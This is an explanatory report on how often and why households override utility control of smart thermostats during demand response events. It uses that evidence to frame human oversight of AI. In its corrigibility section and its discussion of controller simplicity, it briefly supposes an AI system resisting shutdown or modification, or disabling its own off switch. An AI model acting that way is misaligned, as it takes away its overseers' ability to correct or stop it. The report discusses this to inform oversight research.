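# How often people override automated controllers, and what that means for keeping human override of AI

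## What is an override, and which controllers have been studied?

An override is an action by which a person temporarily replaces an automated controller's choice with their own. Some of the best field records of overrides come from buildings, where electric utilities adjust home thermostats remotely and office systems control blinds, lights and heating. The people inside can usually override these systems, and doing so often leaves a record. These records are relevant to artificial intelligence because many plans for keeping AI systems safe rely on a person to step in when a system goes wrong, and those plans fail if nobody does. The records provide evidence about how people behave in that role, but they are poor evidence about how an AI system would behave.

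### An ordinary event

Suppose a household keeps its thermostat at 72°F on a hot weekday. At 4 p.m. the utility, which expects to run short of power, sends a signal that raises the setting to 76°F for three hours. The air conditioner stops and the house slowly warms, reaching 75°F a little after 5 p.m. Someone at home notices and turns the thermostat back to 72°F. The air conditioner starts again and runs continuously until the house has cooled to that temperature. The utility loses this home's reduction in electricity use for the rest of the three hours.

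Demand response is the utilities' term for cutting or shifting electricity use when power is scarce or expensive. An event is a period, usually one to four hours, when the utility adjusts the devices enrolled in its program. The setpoint is the temperature a thermostat is set to hold, and the setpoint offset is how many degrees the utility moves it, here four. Some utilities also use precooling, cooling the house below its usual temperature before the event so that it warms up more slowly.

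One house has little effect on the grid, so utilities enrol thousands. Liddell, Austin and Chakraborty (2026), in *Smart Thermostat DR Gets a Makeover*, put the draw of a central air conditioner at about 3 kilowatts, so cutting it by a third in 10,000 homes takes 10 megawatts off the system. They also give two reasons why the reduction shrinks as an event goes on. Homes warm up to the higher setpoint and their air conditioners switch on again to hold it, and some people get too hot and turn the temperature back down. Both increase the electricity use recorded at the meter, so you can't tell from the meter alone how many people overrode. A study of overrides therefore needs a log from the thermostat itself.

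### From radio switches to thermostats

Remote control of household equipment is decades older than the smart thermostat. The Rural Electrification Administration's *Power System Communications* (1980), a handbook for rural electric cooperatives in the United States, describes early time clocks that kept water heaters off during the hours of highest demand. The practice was little used in the 1950s and 1960s, when a kilowatt of new generating capacity often cost less than $100. It came back in the 1970s as that cost rose, in some cases above $1,000.

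The typical device of the revival was a radio receiver wired into the circuit of an air conditioner or water heater. When it picked up its assigned tone from the utility's transmitter, a relay opened and the appliance stopped. After about seven minutes the relay closed again by itself, unless another signal had arrived. Engineers deliberately made the timing inexact so that a group of compressors would not all restart at once. One cooperative in Cobb County, Georgia, planned to stop its members' compressors for 7 of every 28 minutes at peak, according to the mid-1970s trade article *Cooling-demand controls look good*.

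None of these switches gave the household a button to press. The Rural Electrification Administration expected customers' lives to go on as before because they would be "unaware of the load control function". The U.S. Department of Energy's *Demand Response Programs and Their Impact on Peak Load Energy Usage* (2024) describes the same switches less favorably, noting that homeowners could not override an event and might not understand why the house was too warm.

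*Residential Load Management*, Capehart's survey of large programs at the end of the 1970s, reports how customers responded to load control. Arkansas Power & Light had more than 36,000 air conditioners under radio control by the end of 1979. In its early tests, 91% of the customers who answered a questionnaire felt no discomfort, and 88% could not tell when the device was operating. By September 1979 the company had removed 449 of 33,500 switches, or 1.3%, because of customer dissatisfaction. That is the rate at which customers left the program, and it can't be read as an override rate because nobody in the program could override the control. Leaving a program could also cost money. Detroit Edison, which controlled 200,000 water heaters, charged 35% more for heaters outside its program, and only about 1,000 customers chose to pay.

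Thermostats with two-way communication gave people a control in the house again. In the early 2000s, the Long Island Power Authority ran a system that sent a command to each thermostat. The thermostat confirmed receipt, showed that a reduction was under way, and counted down the time left. If someone overrode the reduction, the thermostat notified the utility, which logged the override. The program grew from 15,469 home air conditioners in 2002 to 23,079 in 2005.

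Current programs mostly work through thermostats that customers already own. The Sacramento Municipal Utility District's program, which Liddell and colleagues evaluated, started in 2022 and now has more than 30,000 participants. It calls at most fifteen events between June and September, none longer than four hours, and customers can always override. Each thermostat manufacturer controls the temperature adjustments with its own algorithm, so two neighbours in one program may experience different events. Companies that pool thermostats across many homes are also expanding to other devices in the home. One of them, Renew Home, became Everyday Electric in October 2026 and launched a "whole-home" virtual power plant, a large set of household devices that a company coordinates as a substitute for power generation (Martucci, 2026, *Smart thermostat aggregator rebrands, launches ‘whole-home’ virtual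 power plant*).

Researchers have also studied a second type of controller, building automation in offices. These systems lower the blinds against the sun, switch lights according to whether anyone is in the room, or run the heating to a schedule. The trade magazine Electrical Contractor reports that in 2018 buildings with occupancy sensors for lighting made up 46% of commercial floorspace. Office controllers differ from a utility's in ways that affect how people treat them. They work every day instead of on a few hot afternoons, they serve the building and its occupants instead of the grid, and several people may share one control.

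### Override, disabling, unenrolment and doing nothing

The person in the kitchen overrode. She could have done other things, and studies that lump them together are hard to compare.

Disabling means switching the automatic function off until someone switches it on again. An override lapses when the event ends or the schedule moves on, but a disabled function stays off even on days when its owner would not have minded it. In *Building automation and perceived control*, Meerbeek, te Kulve and colleagues (2014) studied motorised blinds in 40 Dutch offices. Occupants could override the blinds manually or turn the automatic mode off, and in most of the offices the automatic mode was off. Unenrolment means leaving a utility program, so that the utility can no longer control the device. The Arkansas customers had no other way to refuse.

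The fourth response is to do nothing, which is the hardest to interpret. A household that leaves the thermostat alone may be content, asleep, out, or unaware that anything has happened. A few people also act outside these four categories. *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* (2019) notes that occupants may game a program by turning up the heating before an event they expect, so there is no override to count during the event itself.

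The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of opportunities to override, so it can't be interpreted without knowing what counts as an opportunity. If ten homes each go through five three-hour events, and three of the homes override once each, the override rate is 30% of homes, 6% of home-events, or 2% of home-hours. All three figures are correct, and published rates use different units.

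### What has to happen for an override to work

People correct a controller's unwanted action only when a series of conditions are all met.

1. The person is present, or at least in touch with the device through an app.
2. The person notices that something has changed.
3. The person wants it changed back.
4. The person can reach a control.
5. The person uses it.
6. The control takes effect.

The second link has two parts, since a person must notice the heat and also connect it to the controller. *Radio control of a/c compressors cools energy demand at peak* (1976) reports that the Arkansas engineers could keep an air conditioner off for up to 15 minutes of every hour before customers noticed the heat. About 78% of 206 respondents felt no temperature change after the switches were installed. Among those who reported a malfunction in their air conditioner, 62.3% did not know whether the remote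 control had caused it. Someone in that position is as likely to call a repairman as the utility. The countdown on the Long Island thermostats addressed the second part of the link.

Whether people want to override depends partly on price. Occupants who override may forfeit their incentive payments, according to *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments* (2025), and some Sacramento customers pay an extra 50 cents per kilowatt-hour during events. A warm household may therefore decide to put up with the heat. People can also limit the controller in advance. Ecobee thermostats have a slider on which users choose how many degrees of adjustment they will permit, which leaves them less to object to later.

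Override controls have become easier to reach. Under the customer agreement in OATI's *Smart Thermostat Programs*, the utility can change the setpoint without any action by the customer, who can override the change by turning the thermostat or opening the usual app. But people may not use a control even when they can easily reach it. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) argues that workers need the competence and encouragement to intervene, as well as permission.

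The last link in the chain can fail by design during a lockout, a period in which the operator blocks override. KLIF's *Could Your Utility Program Temporarily Seize Control Of Your Smart Thermostat?* (August 2026) reported on a Colorado woman whose utility program stopped her from lowering her thermostat below 79°F. Every earlier link had held in her case.

In a hypothetical event covering 100 homes, people are present in 70, notice the event in 50, want a change in 20, and override in 15. The override rate is 15%. Of the other 85 homes, 30 are empty, 20 have people who notice nothing, 30 have people who notice and do not mind, and 5 have people who want a change but do not get it. Only the 30 homes where people notice and do not mind come close to accepting what the utility did, and nobody could tell them apart from the other 55 using a log that records only setpoint changes.

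Philosophers and lawyers writing about AI oversight have arrived at a similar list. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) holds that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power roughly corresponds to being able to reach a control that takes effect. Epistemic access corresponds to noticing but is more demanding. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes it as knowing the system, its present state, the possible interventions and their consequences. Intentions match least well, because an overseer can fail at her job by not caring, whereas a householder has no duty to care about a difference of three degrees.

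### Corrigibility and override capacity

A corrigible AI system lets people correct, stop or change it, and does not work against their efforts to do so. The term comes from *Corrigibility* (2015), in which Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues worried that a capable system would by default have incentives to resist shutdown or modification.

Override capacity is people's ability to notice that a controller is doing something they do not want, judge its behavior, and stop or change it in time. It differs from corrigibility, which is whether the machine permits correction. Both matter, because a perfectly corrigible system will go uncorrected if the person overseeing it has stopped looking, and an alert operator can do little with a system that disables its own off switch.

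The division is imperfect. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lists four parts of the original idea of corrigibility, including not deceiving the programmers and preserving their ability to correct the system as it evolves. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) extends the term to a system that helps inform its users and keep them in control. Such a system would also support the human side of the chain, much as the Long Island countdown did. But people may not act on the information they are given, and the building data concern whether they do.

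### Why buildings, and how simple their controllers are

The records are large. *Unmasking the Role of Remote Sensors in Comfort, Energy and Demand Response* (2024) uses data from 112,983 households with ecobee thermostats, 15,379 of which (13.6%) had joined the program behind the slider. The 2019 study of thermostat behaviour used data from 27,000 devices with occupancy sensors. These logs capture what people did at home, where a bad choice made them uncomfortable or cost them money, and don't depend on anyone's memory. Some also provide evidence about the first link of the chain. The data in *Who heeds the call to conserve in an energy emergency?* (2026) show whether a motion sensor detected anyone in the home and whether the thermostat was off, on a constant hold or in an automated mode.

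The logs don't record why people override. *CityLearn v2* (2024), a simulation platform for energy management, counts any departure from the thermostat's programmed settings as an override and generally treats it as a sign of discomfort. That is a sensible default for a model, but people may also change the setting because guests are coming or because they are annoyed with the utility. CityLearn's definition is also broader than a demand response override, since it includes departures from schedules people set themselves.

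The controllers are mostly simple. A radio switch opens a relay, and a typical event changes the thermostat setting by a few degrees. Even the more advanced functions are modest. For example, ecobee's "smart recovery" starts the heating early, based on when a household usually comes home and turns it up. People can feel whether the temperature is uncomfortable, and a house that has grown too warm will cool down again. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a much harder case, in which AI agents carry out multi-step plans, errors compound along the way, some actions cannot be undone, and a sufficiently capable agent may resist being stopped.

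## How often do households override utility control of their thermostats?

During a typical three-hour event on a summer afternoon, about 10% to 25% of households override the utility's thermostat settings. Published figures range from 2% for one winter morning to almost 39% for a set of summer events, and much of that spread comes from how researchers count overrides.

### The published figures

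*A data-driven study of thermostat overrides during demand response events* (Sarran, Gunay and colleagues, 2021) analysed records from 6,389 connected thermostats in North America in the summer of 2019. Events typically began in mid-afternoon and lasted about three hours, and people overrode 12.9% of them. *Beyond Automation* (Bourg, Godinez and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the same study, gives a slightly higher rate of 14.8% for Californian households. The share of the expected power reduction lost to overrides was of the same order as the override rate. Sarran and colleagues caution that their events do not represent every kind of demand response.

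Two other studies found rates nearly three times as high. *Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events* (2023) reports that users overrode 35% of events. Tomat, Vellei and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding patterns of thermostat overrides after demand response events*, found that users had adjusted the thermostat before or during 38.5% of events. All three research teams used Donate Your Data, a scheme in which ecobee thermostat owners share anonymised records with researchers. The gap between 13% and 35% must therefore come from which donors and events each team selected, or from what each team counted, rather than from a difference between donors and other people.

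Utilities and their evaluators usually call an override an opt-out, and some also count cancellations made before an event begins. *Shifting Space Conditioning Load* (Dayem and Mercier, 2021) includes these cancellations in its evaluation of a pilot by two electric cooperatives in rural Indiana. On average, members opted out of 13% of summer events and 6% of winter events.

The largest program with published rates is Ontario's Peak Perks, which grew from about 133,000 participants in June 2024 to almost 146,000 by September. *Peak Perks Program Evaluation Report* (Huston, Wallace and colleagues, 2025) gives opt-out rates of 14% to 33% for the nine events that summer, with higher rates on hotter days. In Southern California, Craig, Vaishnav and Wildstein found that roughly 15% of participants overrode each event (*Quantifying the Impact of Participant Override Behavior*). The sample was 403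 households, according to a companion abstract, *Quantifying the Impact of Override Behavior on a Summer Demand Response Program*.

ComEd, the utility for Chicago and northern Illinois, ran a pilot from July to October 2025 with 1,308 thermostats and 383 electric cars or chargers. Opinion Dynamics' *ComEd Whole Home Optimization Pilot M&V Executive Summary* (2026) mentions separate override rates for thermostats and cars but doesn't give either. It does report that electricity use during the pilot's twelve events fell by 29% for thermostats and 92% for cars.

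Few drivers had anything to override, because hardly any cars were charging during the events. The events ran from 2 to 5 p.m., and most of these drivers already charged overnight. Without an event, the average car would have drawn only 0.18 kilowatts in those hours, far less than a home charger draws when running. These events are therefore not evidence that drivers accept control more readily.

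In February 2026, ecobee announced that homeowners' participation in its own emergency service had averaged 73% in the summer of 2025. This company-reported figure comes from an evaluation by an outside firm, Demand Side Analytics, and is not an override rate.

| Source | Place and year | Sample | Season and event length | Unit counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarran and colleagues | North America, 2019 | 6,389 thermostats | Summer, about 3 hours | Events at each thermostat | 12.9% |
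| *Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events* | Donated ecobee data | – | – | Events | 35% |
| Tomat and colleagues | Canada and US, up to 2019 | 990 thermostats | Summer, 2.5 hours on average | Events at each thermostat, with changes before or during | 38.5% |
| Dayem and Mercier | Indiana, 2020 | 41 to 122 thermostats, 10 events | Summer, 3 hours | Connected thermostats per event, with opt-outs before or during | 13% (6–23%) |
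| Dayem and Mercier | Indiana, 2020–21 | 147 to 169 thermostats, 8 events | Winter, 2 hours | Same | 6% (2–13%) |
| Huston and colleagues | Ontario, 2024 | About 133,000 to 146,000 participants, 9 events | Summer, 3 hours | Participants per event | 14–33% |
| Craig and colleagues | Southern California | 403 households | Summer, various lengths | Participants per event | About 15% |
| Opinion Dynamics | Northern Illinois, 2025 | 1,308 thermostats, 383 cars or chargers, 12 events | Summer, 3 hours | – | No override rate in the summary |
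| ecobee | California, Texas and central US, 2025 | Over 143,000 thermostats, 11 events | Summer | Participation across event hours | 73% participation |

### Changes made before the event

Tomat and colleagues help explain how 13% and 35% could both be right. From donated data on 13,145 homes, they kept the 990 thermostats that had cooling and had joined a demand response program. They found 1,509 events, counting each event once for every thermostat that received it. Households knew a day ahead that an event was coming, and some changed the setpoint by hand before it started. When the event ended, the thermostat returned to the temperature they had picked instead of the scheduled one. Tomat and colleagues call such a manual change a hold action, and they counted it together with interruptions, in which somebody stops the event partway through.

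Most of the 38.5% were holds. On the five dates when events reached the most homes, households adjusted 401 of 1,266 events, or 32%. Tomat and colleagues write that only about 13% of these adjusted events were interruptions, which would be about 4% of all events on those dates. But they also compare their 13% to the 12.9% reported by Sarran and colleagues, which is a share of all events, so they may have meant 13% of all events. Under both readings, interruptions were a minority of the adjustments.

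A hold set before an event doesn't count as an override here, because the event still runs its full course. The hold may not be a response to the event, either. An ecobee hold can last a few hours or indefinitely, so a household that set 72°F in June and never went back to its schedule would count as having adjusted every event in July. Homes with adjusted events started about 0.2°C cooler than the others, which could mean that people were preparing for the event or that they like a cooler house.

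The 35% study used the same pool of data and its result was close to 38.5%, which suggests it may also have counted more than interruptions. But a different choice of homes or years could also have produced the 35% figure.

Dayem and Mercier list the Indiana opt-outs before and during each event separately, which shows how much the rate depends on whether the early ones are counted. Over the ten summer events, members with connected thermostats had 921 opportunities to opt out. They did so 36 times before an event and 90 times during one. The rate is about 14% counting both and 10% counting only opt-outs during the event. (The published figure is 13% because it averages the ten event rates instead of giving every opportunity equal weight.) In winter there were 1,254 opportunities, with 43 opt-outs before events and 37 during them, so leaving out the early ones lowers the rate from 6.4% to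 3%.

The timing of opt-outs can also shift from one day to the next. On August 25, 2020, one member opted out in advance and 18 opted out during the event. When the cooperatives called another event the next day, 21 members opted out in advance and 7 during it. Counting only the opt-outs made during events would show a large drop in overriding on the second day, even though that day had the highest opt-out rate of the pilot.

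### Homes that could not or did not respond

A thermostat that has lost its internet connection never receives the event, so nobody can override it. Dayem and Mercier excluded these thermostats and calculated the override rate as a share of those that were sending data. Dividing by all enrolled thermostats would give a lower rate for the same behavior. If 13 households override and 100 thermostats are connected, the rate is 13%, but counting another 20 offline thermostats would lower it to 11%.

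Bourg and colleagues tracked how 75 thermostats in 63 homes responded to 54 utility control events in a California field test. A thermostat could complete the event, reject it because it was off or set to heating, leave partway through, or return no response, usually because it had lost its Wi-Fi connection. One of the two brands also had a permanent hold, which was closer to disabling utility control than to overriding it, because it blocked the utility's signals for as long as the owner left it on.

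Even the category for leaving partway through includes setpoint changes made by another smart home system, so an automated routine that somebody wrote months earlier can count as an opt-out while the house is empty.

Empty homes lower the override rate. Suppose 30% of homes are empty and 12.9% of all homes override. If no one overrides remotely from a phone, the rate among occupied homes is 18%. The Indiana pilot took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, and about 90% of its thermostats were in "home" mode on summer event days, so Dayem and Mercier expected higher opt-out rates than usual. But "home" is a thermostat setting and does not prove that anyone was there. Tomat and colleagues left occupancy out of their analysis because some donors had not shared it and because motion sensors make mistakes, more often about absence than about presence.

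### Who is in the sample

Households in the Donate Your Data studies bought a particular brand of thermostat, joined a utility program and agreed to share their data with researchers. Each step may select people who are more interested in their thermostats than most. They might override more often because they know how to, or less often because they approve of the program.

Data from Ontario allow a partial check of the last step. Huston and colleagues had electricity meter data for 2,330 participants who agreed to share it. Opt-out rates in this group ranged from 18% to 26% per event in 2024, compared with 14% to 33% among all participants. The volunteers' air conditioners ran about 16% less during the usual event hours, but the ranges of override rates overlap, and the volunteers do not appear especially likely or unlikely to override.

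Utilities also routinely remove participants who opt out often or save little electricity, according to Bourg and colleagues, so the opt-out rate falls even if no household changes its behavior. In Ontario, participants generally opted out more in 2023, the program's first summer, than on equally warm days in 2024. They may have grown used to the events, or dissatisfied people may have left. The program had also added tens of thousands of new participants by 2024, so the comparison involves largely different households.

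### Telling an override from an ordinary adjustment

People often change their thermostats, so some of the 12.9% is probably routine adjustment that happened to coincide with an event. Tomat and colleagues cite earlier research by Kane and Sharma, who found that more than half of manual changes were not reactions to a scheduled change in temperature. Someone who turns the cooling up every day after work will also do it on event days, and the log will record an override. Sarran and colleagues found that how often people habitually changed their setpoint was among the factors that most affected the override rate.

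Comparing event days with similar days that had no event could separate reactions to the utility's control from ordinary thermostat changes. If 4% of homes lower the setpoint between 3 and 6 p.m. on a normal hot day and 13% do so during an event, the event accounts for about nine percentage points. The utility loses the electricity savings from all 13%, whatever people's reasons, but that figure overstates how many people were reacting to its control.

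People's own reports of opting out are unreliable. Huston and colleagues surveyed 156 Peak Perks participants, and 18% of ecobee owners and 2% of Nest owners said they had opted out of events. Yet 38% of the ecobee owners said they adjusted their thermostats to stay comfortable during events. The evaluation counts any adjustment during an event as an opt-out, so some people seem to have overridden the utility without thinking of it as opting out. The grid operator and the company running the program for it also acknowledged that their definitions of opting out differed.

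### Why 73% participation does not mean that 27% overrode

The service behind the 73% figure raises cooling setpoints slightly when the grid is in danger of running short. Owners can leave an event at any time. According to ecobee's product page, *Grid Resiliency*, the company enrols eligible thermostats itself and then informs customers by email and in its app. The page gives a participation rate of about 90% for a single test event with Evergy, a utility in Kansas and Missouri.

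ecobee gives no definition of participation alongside these numbers, so the 27% who did not participate could include thermostats that were offline or switched off. The average also runs "across all event hours", and that makes a second difference. Someone who overrides after two hours of a three-hour event has participated for two hours, and an hourly average gives credit for both.

Each of the following invented cases involves 100 homes and a three-hour event. All overrides happen at the end of the first or second hour.

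| What happens | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Average participation | Homes that override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 homes are offline throughout | 73 | 73 | 73 | 73% | 0 |
| 17 homes are offline; 10 override after hour 1 and 10 after hour 2 | 83 | 73 | 63 | 73% | 20 |
| All homes are online; 27 override after hour 1 and 27 after hour 2 | 100 | 73 | 46 | 73% | 54 |

So 73% participation could mean that no homes overrode the utility, or that more than half did. The middle case is closest to the rates other studies have measured, but we can't tell from ecobee's figure whether it is correct.

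In the California field test, participation rose on hotter days, but the opt-out rate stayed about the same. Fewer thermostats rejected the signal, probably because more of them were in cooling mode, and more completed the event. Someone who saw only the completion rates would have concluded that people became more tolerant of utility control as the weather got hotter.

### From one event to a whole summer

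The override rate per event is not enough to calculate how many households override at least once in a season, because that also depends on whether the same households override each time.

Liddell and colleagues report that the Sacramento program described earlier called 15 events in 2022 and 15 again in 2024. Suppose a program calls 15 events in a summer and 12.9% of households override each one. If all households are alike and each event is independent of the others, the chance that a household gets through all 15 without overriding is 0.871^15, or about 0.126. About 87% of households would therefore override at least once.

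Now suppose that the same households override every time. Then 12.9% of households override in all 15 events, and the other 87.1% never do. The utility would see the same override rate at each event and total for the summer, about 194 overrides per 100 households.

Real programs presumably fall in between. For example, suppose one household in five overrides half of its events, while each of the others has about a 3.6% chance of overriding any given event. The average override rate is still 12.9%. Over 15 events, 54% of households would override at least once, but the fifth that override often would account for more than three-quarters of all overrides.

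A utility would need to respond differently to these two cases. In the first, nearly everyone has used the override and knows it works, and the utility has to address occasional discomfort across all its homes. In the second, every event works badly for the same small group, and nobody else has ever tried the override.

### How concentrated overriding is

There is good evidence that a household's overrides are not independent of one another. *Factors Affecting Override Behavior during Demand Flexibility from High-Resolution Smart Thermostat Data* (2022), which covers about 5,000 enrolled US households, reports that a history of overriding was a critical factor in predicting how occupants responded to later events. Sarran and colleagues found that previous experience with demand response and the habit of changing the setpoint both affected the override rate. These results mean that some households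 consistently override more than others, so the 87% figure is too high for a program with the same average rate.

*Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events* divides users into "compliant" ones, who rarely override, and "non-compliant" ones, who often do. The researchers could classify people from general information about their habits and preferences, without data on how they behaved in earlier events. This supports the idea that households differ in lasting ways. It doesn't show that there are two natural groups, because an algorithm designed to sort people into two categories will do so even if their override rates vary smoothly.

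The same few households can't have done all the overriding in Ontario either, because the rate was 14% at one event and 33% at another. At least a third of those taking part in the second event must have opted out at least once that summer. If every event had a rate of only 14% and all were independent, 74% of households would have opted out at least once over nine events. The true share could be anywhere from a third to about 74%, or somewhat higher, since most events had rates above 14%.

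The logged figure of at least a third also casts doubt on the survey answers of 2% and 18%. It seems more likely that many respondents had forgotten their overrides, or never thought of them as opting out, than that the respondents were unusually compliant.

The two August events in Indiana may also reflect persistence. Many of the 18 members who opted out partway through the first event were plausibly among the 21 who opted out before the second started, but this is a guess because the published counts don't identify households. Tomat and colleagues' data don't help much either, because their thermostats went through an average of only 1.52 events each, too few to distinguish a habit from a one-time override. A count of each household's overrides over a full season, including households that later left or that the utility removed, would settle the question.

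### The range the evidence supports

A reasonable estimate is that 10% to 25% of households with a working, connected thermostat override utility control during a summer event of about three hours. Rates for individual events have ranged from 6% to 33%. The low end of the estimate counts only changes people made during the event in Indiana, and the high end reflects warm days in Ontario. The 35% and 38.5% figures are outside this range. The 38.5% figure includes many changes that people made before an event and that did not interrupt it.

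Override rates appear to be lower in winter, but the evidence is limited. The rate averaged 6% in the Indiana winter events, but those events were an hour shorter than the summer ones and took place in the morning, so the season may not be the reason.

The estimate applies to mild control. In Tomat and colleagues' data, the most common setpoint offset was 2.2°C (about 4°F), and the median offsets in Indiana were between 2°F and 4°F. Households had chosen to join these programs and could override at any time. They generally had advance notice of events and faced only a limited number each summer.

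## What makes people override?

Discomfort is the most common reason people give for changing a thermostat, and they override more often when events last longer. But temperature and elapsed time don't predict well when a particular person will override. Some override before the room has warmed noticeably, and others change the thermostat at the same hour every day, whether or not there is an event.

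### From a new setpoint to an override

After the utility raises the setpoint, the house warms at a rate that depends on the insulation, the sun and the weather. When the people inside get too warm, they can take off a sweater, switch on a fan, open a window or turn down the thermostat. Only turning down the thermostat is an override.

How far people turn a thermostat down depends partly on how they think it works. In *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics*, Michael Kane and Kunind Sharma cite earlier research in which about a third of people treated a thermostat like a valve, expecting a lower setting to cool the room faster. An ordinary air conditioner runs until the room reaches the setpoint, so these people overshoot and have to adjust again. About 20% of the users in Kane and Sharma's data followed a first change with at least two more in a row, so a single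 spell of discomfort can be logged as several overrides. Bourg and colleagues report that people who opted out in the California field test also overshot, setting the thermostat about a degree beyond its pre-event setting.

### How quickly people act

A time-to-override curve shows what share of people have overridden by each minute after a setpoint change. Kane and Sharma drew theirs from donated ecobee data, mainly from 1,410 homes whose owners said they lived alone, because one person's reactions are easier to follow than a family's. They measured the time from each setpoint change to the next manual change. They kept only cases where motion sensors suggested that someone was home throughout and the manual change came within two hours.

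The median time was 28 minutes when people moved the setpoint by 2°F and 15 minutes when they moved it by 8°F. The results for all 27,000 or so homes were within three minutes of these. For people who wanted more cooling, the fitted median is about 32 × e^(−0.083d) minutes, where d is the number of degrees they moved the setpoint. Each extra degree therefore shortens the median by about 8%.

The 8°F median is the size of the person's own correction, and the utility or the schedule may have moved the setpoint by a different amount. The median time of half an hour covers only people who overrode. If 13 of 100 homes override during an event and their median time is 30 minutes, only six or seven homes have overridden by then. The data also contained too few demand response events to analyse separately, and more than half of the manual changes replaced a setting that the same person had chosen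 earlier, so the curve mostly describes how people revise their everyday thermostat settings.

Larger corrections tend to come sooner, and this correlation has at least two plausible explanations. Strong discomfort could make people act sooner and turn the thermostat further. Alternatively, the thermostat could switch to its "away" setting while someone is still at home. That moves the setpoint a long way, so a person who undoes the change makes a large correction without having felt any heat.

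The size of the correction is also a weak guide to when people act. Sharma's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *Data–Driven Modeling of Dynamic Occupant Thermostat Override Behavior for Demand Response Applications*, compared the fitted curve with the assumption that everyone acts after 90 minutes. In the cooling season, the typical error was 58 minutes with the curve and 64 minutes with the fixed assumption.

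### Why some responses come before the heat

In the single-occupant homes, 24% of the manual changes came within ten minutes of the previous setpoint change. A house that warms by 3°F in an hour gains only half a degree in ten minutes. Kane and Sharma suggest that these people knew the schedule, or saw or heard the thermostat change. Some were probably also correcting a setting they had just entered themselves.

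Responses peaked a second time at 15 to 20 minutes and then tailed off. The average response time was 55 minutes, or 72 without the early group. The two peaks fit the idea that people can respond either to what they know about the controller or to what they feel. Advance notice allows an even earlier response, like the hold actions that Tomat and colleagues counted. This difference matters for override capacity because someone who knows what a controller has done can reverse it before it has had much effect, without waiting to feel the heat.

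### Delay, threshold or build-up

Sharma also compared three theories of what happens between the setpoint change and the override. One holds that people act after a fixed delay, whatever the temperature. Another holds that they act as soon as the temperature leaves their comfort zone. The third, which Sharma introduced as Thermal Frustration Theory, holds that discomfort accumulates until the person has had enough. It can be written as

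F(now) = α × F(before) + β × (T − C)

where F is the level of frustration, T is the indoor temperature and C is the temperature the person prefers. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the share of earlier frustration that carries over to the next time step, and β is the weight of the present discomfort. F goes back to zero when the motion sensor detects nobody, and the person overrides when F passes a personal threshold.

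For example, with five-minute time steps, α at 0.9, β at 1 and a threshold of 15, a room that stays 4°F too warm brings the person to the threshold in 25 minutes, and one that stays 2°F too warm does so in 70 minutes. At 1°F too warm, frustration levels off at 10 and the person never overrides. The theory can therefore explain why people put up with mild discomfort indefinitely and with stronger discomfort for a while.

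The frustration theory did not predict behavior well, however. Sharma fitted all three theories to 634 thermostats, each with at least 25 manual changes, and set aside the changes that looked routine. All three scored about 0.1 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction. Sharma prefers the frustration theory because it did best on a second measure, which reflects how often a model ranks a moment when someone acted above one when nobody did. It scored 49%, against 47% for the comfort zone and 39% for the fixed delay. But guessing would score 50%, so these scores are no reason to prefer any of the theories. Discomfort may well build up as the frustration theory proposes, but thermostat data alone don't show it.

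In an interview published by the American Society of Heating, Refrigerating and Air-Conditioning Engineers, *How Users Overriding Smart Thermostats Affects Energy Performance*, another researcher describes a similar problem. The researcher looked for thermostats that people repeatedly overrode under similar conditions, but the conditions were surprisingly different from one override to the next, and most thermostats had few overrides to learn from.

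### Which households and which days

Overrides are easier to predict for large groups. *Factors Affecting Override Behavior during Demand Flexibility from High-Resolution Smart Thermostat Data*, a US national laboratory's study of about 5,000 households, used fixed-effects regression. This method gives each group in the data, such as a region or household, its own baseline and estimates which factors are associated with more or less overriding than that baseline. If each household has a baseline, for example, the regression compares a household's hot days with its own cooler days, so lasting differences between households don't distort the estimate for heat.

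Besides earlier overrides, the study identified indoor and outdoor temperature, housing type and earlier exposure to events as critical factors. Semi-detached houses generally had the highest override rates. Housing type doesn't change from day to day, so this result must come from comparing different households, which may also differ in income, insulation or family size. It therefore doesn't show that living in a semi-detached house causes people to override.

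Earlier overrides are hard to interpret for a similar reason. People who have overridden once may do it again because they have learned that it works and has little downside, or because their house heats up quickly, which would cause both overrides. A utility can forecast overrides without knowing which explanation is right, but the difference matters to anyone who hopes that practising an override will make people readier to use it later.

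Outdoor heat has no consistent effect across programs either, since opt-outs rose with it in Ontario but not in the California field test.

### Longer events

Utilities choose when to call events and how far to move the setpoint, and they tend to call events on the hottest days. Records of past events therefore mix the effects of the weather with the effects of the automated control. Trials in which researchers set the conditions are better evidence of what causes overrides, but those that recorded overrides closely have been tiny.

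*Enhancing Participation in Residential Demand Response*, by Nambiar, Rosenberg and colleagues, describes two field studies. The first was in five apartments in a senior housing center in Stockton, California, where the team installed smart thermostats and ceiling fans in late summer 2023. The second was the following winter in three houses with new heat pumps in Cordova, Alaska. The researchers picked the days for demand response events at random and planned 20 events per home in Stockton and 65 in Cordova. Each event lasted one to three hours and shifted the thermostat setpoint by 1°F to 5°F in Stockton and by up to 6°F in Cordova.

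Nobody in Cordova overrode a one-hour event, and overrides became more common as events lengthened to two and then three hours. In events shorter than two hours, length seemed to matter more than the size of the offset. In longer events, both seemed to matter. Some people also turned on other heaters during events. If those heaters are electric, they can undo the utility's savings without an override.

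A longer event gives people more time to override, so the override rate per event would rise even if their discomfort stayed the same. Kane and Sharma cite a National Grid pilot in Worcester, Massachusetts, in which 10% of participants opted out of a three-hour event and up to 30% opted out of an eight-hour one. Both work out to between 3 and 4 percentage points per hour, so if the events were otherwise similar, there is no sign that people became less tolerant as an event went on. The Cordova result suggests a change over time, because a steady hourly rate would have produced some overrides in the first hour, but three households are too few to be sure.

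### Does precooling prevent overrides?

Utilities precool homes partly in the hope that the event will end before anyone is uncomfortable enough to override. Bourg and colleagues found that evaluations of several Californian utility programs repeated the claim that precooling reduces opt-outs, but none had directly compared events with and without precooling.

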